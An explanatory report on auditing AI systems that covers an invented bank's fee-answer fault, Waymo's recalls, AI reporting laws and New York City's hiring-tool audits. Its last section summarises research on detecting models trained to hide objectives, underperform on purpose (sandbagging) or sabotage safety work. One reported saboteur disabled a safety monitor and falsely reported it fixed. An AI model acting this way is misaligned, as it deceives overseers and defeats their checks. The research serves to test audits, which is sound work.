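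| Reach | About 800 Polish conversations a month (probably 430 to 1,300) |
| Cause | The assistant retrieves last year's Polish schedule because the new one has no language label; confirmed in the test copy |
| Owner | Head of the assistant's product team |
| Deadline | Stop the wrong answers today, repair within 14 days, repay customers within 30 |

The reach is given as a range because 12 failures in 60 are consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 32%. The owner should be one person with the authority to get the work done, including work by other departments. If the auditors only suspect a cause, they should say so, or the team may repair the wrong thing.

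Regulators ask for similar records. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated the driverless taxi company Waymo in 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the exact software version in each incident, separate dates for the incident and the report, and how Waymo first learned of the incident. For every related software change, NHTSA wanted the reason, the versions before and after, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version. The bank could copy most of these fields.

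### Limiting the harm before the repair

The bank has five immediate choices, and it should settle in advance who can make each one.

| Choice | When it suits | Main drawback | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | A leak or an unauthorised action | Customers lose the service | Any duty manager, without asking first |
| Roll back | The fault began with a recent change | Old faults may return | The engineer on call |
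| Restrict | The fault affects one task or group | The limits may be too narrow | The product owner |
| Warn | The harm is minor and customers can check the answer | Many people ignore warnings | The product owner and the compliance team |
| Accept | The failure rate is within tolerance and a repair would do more harm than good | The fault remains | The risk committee, in writing, with an expiry date |

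Junior staff should be able to stop the assistant, but only senior staff outside the product team should be able to leave a known fault in place. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts service for a few hours, while an accepted fault can remain for years.

The bank chooses to restrict the assistant and sends Polish questions about fees to human advisers. Rolling back wouldn't help, because the fees changed on 2 March and the earlier version has only the old schedule.

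Waymo also separates urgent restrictions from formal recall decisions. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the next day, and a separate Safety Board decided on a formal recall on 8 June. If the committee had waited for the board, the cars could have stayed on the freeways for almost three more weeks.

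### Waymo's school-bus recall

A repair can pass its tests and still not fix the problem in actual use. In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on when the software calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, when the company's own monitoring detected it.

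Outsiders found the problem separately. A media report about a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. The Austin school district in Texas then checked video from its buses' stop-arm cameras. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found 20 violations since the first week of the school year, none of which its bus drivers had reported. Some of these violations may have had another cause, because the count starts before Waymo's first known case.

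Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company tested a software update and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. In December, it filed the recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A district police official told the Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had at first rejected the district's concerns and refused to pause its service while children were getting on and off buses. When it announced the recall, Waymo said its fixes were sufficient and again declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

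The violations continued, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes one on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so people make this mistake too. The November repair was aimed at the car's decision to get out of the way, not at errors by remote assistants. The pause that the district had asked for would have prevented this violation.

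In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair was supposed to be complete. The query doesn't establish that the repair failed, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour and received no citations since March.

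The repair may even have fixed the intended fault. Waymo's cars had been widely running the faulty release for only about two months before the repair, so a longer period afterwards could include more incidents even if they happened less often. To compare the two periods, NHTSA needs to know how many times the cars encountered a stopped school bus, and it requested that number from Waymo in December 2025. NHTSA keeps its total incident counts confidential, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

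Waymo and NHTSA also defined the problem differently, and the difference matters. Waymo's recall covers cars that stop and then move off too soon because of one software error. NHTSA's investigation covers any Waymo car that passes a bus with its stop arm out, and NHTSA counts remote assistance as part of the system. The problem Waymo defined may have ended in November 2025, but the one NHTSA defined clearly did not. The bank should therefore define its finding as "wrong fees in Polish", not "missing language label".

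### Waymo's later recalls

Waymo issued at least four more recalls in 2026:

| Fault | Response | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Cars may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April | Final remedy still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall |
| Cars enter freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions in May, new software from 16 to 29 June | Similar incidents in October and November |
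| Cars enter closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving since November | No final remedy as of 30 November |
| Cars don't stay stopped when an officer directs traffic | New software by 6 November | Repair complete before Waymo filed the recall |

The two freeway recalls are the most useful for planning a retest. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how the cars responded to closures. The situation in May was slightly different, with seven cars near San Francisco driving between cones into closed lanes. Waymo then updated the software, and KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reports that passengers were back on freeways by late July.

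Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway service nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company attributes the latest fault to "unusual circumstances" and has had no reports of collisions or injuries from it. Waymo twice returned its cars to the freeways after a repair, and both times they later drove into closed lanes, though the autumn incidents may have a new cause.

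### Retesting the repair

The bank's retest has four parts:

1. **Repeat the failing cases.** The auditors ask the 12 original questions again, several times each. A failure here means that the repair hasn't worked.
2. **Draw fresh cases from the affected subgroup.** They take other Polish conversations at random, leaving out any that the engineers used to find the cause.
3. **Check for side effects.** They test English fee questions, Polish questions on other topics and the account tool.
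4. **Keep the cases.** The original failures become permanent tests that run before every future change. The expected answer should come from the current fee schedule, or the tests will start failing correct answers when the fees change.

Passing the first part alone is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. An engineer could pass it by writing the 12 correct answers into the prompt, and even a real repair can miss a second cause. If that second cause accounts for a tenth of the failures, there is a 28% chance (0.9^12) that none of the 12 cases comes from it. The repair could then pass all 12 while the assistant still gave wrong fees in 2% of Polish conversations, twice the tolerance. A fresh sample of 299 would contain about six such failures and would almost certainly reveal the problem.

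At the invented bank, the product team adds the missing label on day 9, and all 12 original cases pass. The auditors then start replaying questions from 628 new Polish conversations in the test copy, with two failures allowed. They stop after about 150 conversations, when they find a third failure. In all three failures, the customer had typed without Polish accents, writing "splata" for "spłata" (repayment), so the search found no match in the new schedule and returned an old summary.

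The team repairs the search on day 19, missing the 14-day deadline, and the finding stays on the overdue list. The auditors draw another 628 conversations and find one failure, which is within the limit. They find no new errors in English. On day 23, the assistant starts answering Polish fee questions again.

Replayed questions can't show how customers would respond to the new answers, so the bank also has to check the repair in use. Over the next month, the auditors mark 628 live Polish conversations, again allowing up to two failures. They also watch for new complaints about Polish fees, though a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the repair worked.

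### Closing a finding and measuring the programme

The bank closes a finding only when all of these are true:

- The engineers have confirmed the cause, or recorded why they couldn't.
- The original cases, the fresh cases and the checks for side effects have all passed.
- The failure rate in live use is within tolerance.
- The failing cases are in the permanent tests.
- The bank has told the affected customers and put right their losses.
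- Someone who didn't make the repair has signed it off.

The Polish finding closes on day 58, after the bank has searched its stored conversations for the old fee and repaid the difference to customers who relied on it. If the bank decides not to fix a fault, it should mark the finding "accepted" rather than closed, so that the fault stays visible, and review it when the acceptance expires.

The bank also needs to know how well the programme is working. Useful measures include the time from the first report to the first restriction, the time to a repair that passes its retest, the number of overdue findings, and the share of faults that return within a year.

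Each of these measures can mislead. If the bank closes eight findings in an average of 12 days but leaves two open for 200 days, the average for closed findings is still 12 days, so the bank should also report the age of open findings. A team can also shorten its repair times by closing findings too early, but then more faults will return. The share of repaired faults that return is imprecise when there are few findings. If two of 25 repaired faults come back, the measured share is 8%, but the true long-run rate could be anywhere from 1% to 26%. The number of findings is a poor measure of quality because it also falls when auditors search less thoroughly.

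### Legal duties to monitor and report

Some AI providers must also report certain faults to a regulator. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

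California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include cases where loss of control over a model causes injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

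| Law | Event | Latest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

The EU time limits are maximums. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and can send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The bank should therefore save a copy of the faulty version before repairing it.

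The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect until the new dates. Companies should confirm these dates in the current official text of the Act.

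SB 53 also requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send summaries to the state every three months, or on another agreed schedule, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law also gives members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

Neither law is likely to cover the Polish fee finding. The assistant explains loans but doesn't assess who can have one, and the bank doesn't train frontier models, though its supplier may. If the assistant began scoring customers' creditworthiness, it would probably count as high-risk in the EU. Even without that change, if the account tool showed one customer's balance to another, the bank would generally have 72 hours to notify the regulator under EU data protection law, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

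## New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Employers must also publish a summary of each audit, so outsiders can see the results.

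### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to give candidates a score, category, ranking or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If a tool counts for 30% of a decision and an interview counts for 40%, the law probably doesn't cover the tool. It probably doesn't cover software that searches a CV database for people to invite either, because they haven't applied yet.

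The auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer's public summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Employers must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines go up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

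The central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio for women is then 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Auditors calculate this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. They may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

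US regulators generally follow the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". One of the city's sample audits, for an invented tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

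If a tool gives scores, the auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so the required calculation can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply (invented figures), and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 48% / 52%, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of them are men, the ratio is 7% / 13%, or 0.54.

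### What the published audits contained

The city keeps no central register of audits, so researchers had to search company websites. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours on the search they describe in *Auditing the Audits*. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had a published audit.

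In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. One low ratio is not necessarily alarming, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some of them for very small groups. The city's main sample audit, of an invented tool, has 23. Only the ratio for Native American women is below 0.8, at 0.789, because the tool selected 7 of 17. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

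*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite, found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% figure. If 4% of ratios are low and they occur independently, an audit with 23 ratios has a 61% chance of containing at least one. The 53% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. Some of the low ratios may still be serious. None came from comparing men with women overall, but in 41% of them the tool had favoured a non-White group less than four-fifths as often as White applicants.

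Auditors didn't calculate the ratio consistently. Fifty-four percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rules require.

The data were a bigger problem. Auditors normally have to use records of the tool's real decisions, but can use "test data" if they judge that there are too few records. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in another 9% the researchers couldn't tell what kind of data the auditors had used. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random-number function. If every applicant's score comes from the same random process, large groups will have ratios close to 1, however biased the real tool is. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

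Some companies nevertheless presented their results as reassuring. One dashboard based entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear". Another auditor declared that tools "passed" even when most applicants' demographic details were missing. The researchers found no published case of that auditor failing a tool.

The researchers also found 25 reports from 2023 but 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, and the researchers may have missed some reports. Employers sometimes posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous one.

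Some of the 2024 audits seemed to use data from the same period as the previous year's audits, so they couldn't have detected a fault that appeared after that period. Many reports also lacked basic details, and 86% omitted the date the employer first used the tool. Without version numbers, readers couldn't properly compare one year's ratios with the next year's.

### How much missing data can hide

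In 83% of the audits, the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered those whose details were known. The city doesn't allow auditors to infer race or sex, for example from names. The required calculations leave out applicants with missing details, and the summary includes only how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change a result. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants have no recorded race. If all *x* belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate is as low as it can be. If it selected them all, the rate is as high as it can be:

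*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the limits for the impact ratio. The researchers kept the other groups' rates fixed to simplify the calculation.

The city's main sample audit makes a good test case. The invented tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, so the selection rates were 43.6% and 51.7% and the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.84. The tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If race was the missing detail for all of them, and all of them were Black, the lower limit is

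(170 / 640) / (412 / 797) = 0.266 / 0.517 = 0.51.

The upper limit is (420 / 640) / 0.517 = 1.27. A group whose ratio looks acceptable could therefore be at a severe disadvantage or a clear advantage.

It is very unlikely that all 250 belong to one group. A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants have the same racial mix as the known ones, 15% of whom are Black. About 38 of the 250 would then be Black.

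| Assumption about the 250 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| About 38 are Black | 0.77 | 0.94 |

In the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Both figures are worst cases rather than estimates of how many tools discriminate, and they presumably include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published. The milder assumption may be too optimistic, because people who fear discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

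Employers could narrow these limits without asking applicants for more information, because they know how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 120 of the 250 in the sample audit, it rejected only 130. At worst, all 130 rejected applicants were Black and none of the 120 selected were, which gives a ratio of (170 / 520) / 0.517, or 0.63 instead of 0.51. The law doesn't require auditors to report selection rates for people with unknown details, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that they do.

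### Averages that hide bias in particular jobs

The city lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules may well allow this, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from such a report how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

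Combining jobs can also hide discrimination. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
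|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool disadvantages Black applicants in finance and White applicants in the warehouse, but the combined result looks perfectly fair.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose software asks applicants to play online games and then recommends some of them. Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for White applicants, and no racial group had a ratio below 0.8.

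They then analysed each position separately, as US guidelines on employment discrimination require. They counted a position as showing "adverse impact" only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group in each of these positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

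Stanford HAI's article says that 26% of Black applicants were affected, and *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) repeats the figure. In the study, the 26% refers to applications, and 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one such position.

Dunham's title also needs qualification. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022, before the city began enforcing the law, so the software "passed" only in the sense that its combined ratios were above 0.8. The study covers one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads CVs. A low ratio also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the researchers couldn't tell whether a fairer method would have met the same business need. However, about 60% of the applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers expect their figures to understate the problem.

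Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for each position, but a single position may have few applicants. In that case, an employer could combine several years of data for the same job, which is much less likely to hide a problem than combining warehouse and finance jobs. The researchers also had to correct for chance results across hundreds of positions, which lowered the share of positions found to disadvantage Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

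The study also found that among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An audit of one employer can't reveal this problem, because each employer's results could look reasonable even if the same people were failing at all of them.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't easily check. One company could need an audit while another using the same software doesn't, because the second gives more weight to interviews. The public can therefore confirm that some employers comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

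In one study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers may not use such tools, may not know about the law, or may have decided that it doesn't apply to them. They may also have been looking for an auditor, hidden the report somewhere obscure, or commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Employers can also send the notices by post or email, so not finding a notice online is even weaker evidence that an employer didn't provide one.

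Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A company with a bad result might reasonably prefer to risk the fine than to publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. The published audits may therefore come mostly from companies with good results, which could help explain why nearly all the ratios in the study were above 0.8.

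The law may also have had effects that counting audits can't measure. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. An employer's website doesn't show whether it gave up its tool or kept using it illegally. It is also unclear whether applicants were better off, because the law doesn't require audits of human recruiters.

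### How the city checked compliance

The city's enforcement agency relied mainly on complaints, which is a poor way to find violations that applicants can't see. DiNapoli's office had already criticised the city's inventory of its own AI tools. In December 2025 it published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

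The state auditors phoned 311, the city's general helpline, and tried to complain about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of these test calls, so those calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Most of the calls didn't appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools, so the low number of recorded complaints was weak evidence of how many employers were complying.

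The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality and independence of the audits, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. City staff didn't use their formal workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though both were available.

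The 17 are only possible violations. The agency took its list of companies from work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which included only companies that had published something, so the comparison can't measure how many employers were using unaudited tools.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, checks that employers repeat their audits every year, and more help from the technology office. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

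But the agency refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the state auditors had found. These refusals weaken its claim about widespread non-compliance, because an agency that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that audits hiring tools and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

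Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the state auditors concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it.

The agency has since gained a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November briefing on his first ten months, reports that the mayor has increased the agency's budget and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. The briefing lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy for AI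 emphasises enforcing existing laws. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

More staff could remove the agency's main reason for waiting for complaints. But to find employers that wrongly claim an exemption, investigators would have to learn how much weight recruiters give the software. They could start by asking vendors for a list of customers in the city, then interview recruiters at the companies that haven't published an audit.

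## Whether repeated audits prevent harm

New York City's law has led to at least 116 published audits, but they reveal very little about whether employers now treat applicants more fairly. An audit programme prevents harm only if five links hold:

1. The audit detects the fault.
2. Detection comes before the harm, or before most of it.
3. Someone with the power to act does so.
4. The repair works.
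5. Harm falls.

Harm can continue even after an AI system is successfully repaired. For example, if the system gave wrong answers to questions about fees asked in Polish, the bank might send those questions to human advisers who make the same mistake.

As an invented example, suppose the bank's audits detect 60% of serious faults, and 70% of those in time to prevent most of the damage. The bank acts on 80% of the timely findings, and 90% of those repairs work. The programme then prevents most of the damage from about 30% of serious faults (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). Raising detection to 90% would increase that to 45%. But if the bank acted on only 20% of the timely findings, the figure would be only 13% even with perfect detection.

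This calculation leaves out deterrence, since a product team that expects an audit may make fewer mistakes. It also counts late detection as worthless, although finding a fault late can still prevent harm. If an audit finds the Polish fault after three months and customers would otherwise have exposed it after a year, the audit prevents about 9,000 wrong answers, but customers will already have received the first 3,000.

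No single body of evidence tests the whole chain for AI:

| Evidence | Links it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind searches for planted flaws | Detection | The flaws are mostly artificial |
| A repeat test of face-analysis products | Action and repair | Nobody chose the companies at random |
| A model that OpenAI shelved before release | Detection, timing and action | It is one case |
| Yearly audits of large online platforms | Action and repair, in principle | Auditors use inconsistent methods |
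| A trial of workplace inspections | Harm | The inspectors weren't checking AI |

### Why successes are hard to count

When engineers fix a fault before release, nobody is hurt and there is usually no public record. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. Failures are much easier to find, because customers complain and journalists write about them. Published cases, such as the Claude Code bug that users noticed after Anthropic's tests missed it, may therefore make audits look less effective than they are. Companies can also choose which successes to announce, which makes audits look more effective than they are.

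The bank has all its own records, but it can't observe what would have happened without the audit. If wrong answers about fees halve after an audit, the repair may have worked, or the bank may have simplified its fees that month. For each finding, the bank can measure how many customers the fault affected per month, but it can only guess how long the fault would otherwise have lasted. Any claim about harm prevented depends on that guess.

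### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well audits detect flaws by planting one and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only send the model questions, without access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its training data.

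Later exercises varied the flaws and the auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that attempted the same puzzle, which they can repeat many times without remembering the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests and others were harmless. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues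 (2026) had a researcher sabotage AI safety experiments, then asked 25 people to work out which had been sabotaged and how.

| Exercise | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Questions only | The one team failed |
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data as well | Three teams succeeded |
| Anthropic | Chat, training data and tools for looking inside the model | Agents solved it in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
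| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | An AI agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and a tool that generates many varied prompts | 58.0% with the best tool |
| Taylor and colleagues | Prompts, test records and model internals | One of five models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | Permission to train the models as well | Two of five |
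| Treutlein and colleagues | An automated auditing agent alone | One of three saboteurs found |
| Treutlein and colleagues | The same agent and a human auditor | All five models classified correctly |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Full research records, AI help and new experiments | 17% of chances to identify a planted flaw fully succeeded |

The results vary so much partly because some flaws were much better hidden than others. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to conceal anything. When one was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, it switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that the service was fixed. Taylor and colleagues' opponents trained models to imitate a weaker model's answers, and gave harmless models odd habits, such as double negatives, to attract suspicion.

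In the first phase, the auditors missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After they were allowed to train the models, they found the one they had missed, but three of their five verdicts were still wrong. An auditor who flags every model will catch every underperforming one, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Shenoy and colleagues found a similar problem. Their auditors gave a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few audits, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also calculated that if 1% of real projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the projects flagged by such auditors would be sabotaged.

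In Anthropic's exercise, the automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for the audit. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but its overall report left out the evidence against two of the sabotaging models, whose average scores were similar to those of the harmless models. The human auditor caught them by reading the most suspicious conversations. If an AI summarizes the assistant's conversations, the bank's auditors should also read the most suspicious ones themselves.

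### What deeper access adds

The exercise by Marks and colleagues suggests that access to a model's weights and training data is decisive, but other results are less clear. In AuditBench, the three most effective tools generated many prompts and sent them in unusual formats, for example with the beginning of the model's reply already written. None of the three looked inside the model. Tools that did raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one relatively easy group of models, but lowered it on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

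Those figures come from audits by a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could make ten guesses in each attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The model often used its tools badly or followed false leads, so a better auditor might gain more from the same access.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access more systematically. They trained small auditing programs for three tasks, varying each program's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the model it could see.

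- **Measuring unfairness:** the programs estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and larger programs helped much more than access to the model's internals, because the predictions already contained the necessary information.
- **Detecting faked answers:** a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question. Programs that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many they saw. Access to the model's inner workings raised their accuracy at telling faked answers from real ones to roughly 69% on average.
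- **Detecting lies:** with 3,000 conversations but no view inside the model, programs ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply 90% of the time. With one internal layer and only 100 conversations, they managed 92%, and with both the layer and 3,000 conversations, 98%.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, averaging 67% even with the most data and full access. Extra training data sometimes made them worse. An auditor who tests a detector only on familiar faults could therefore be badly overconfident about new ones.

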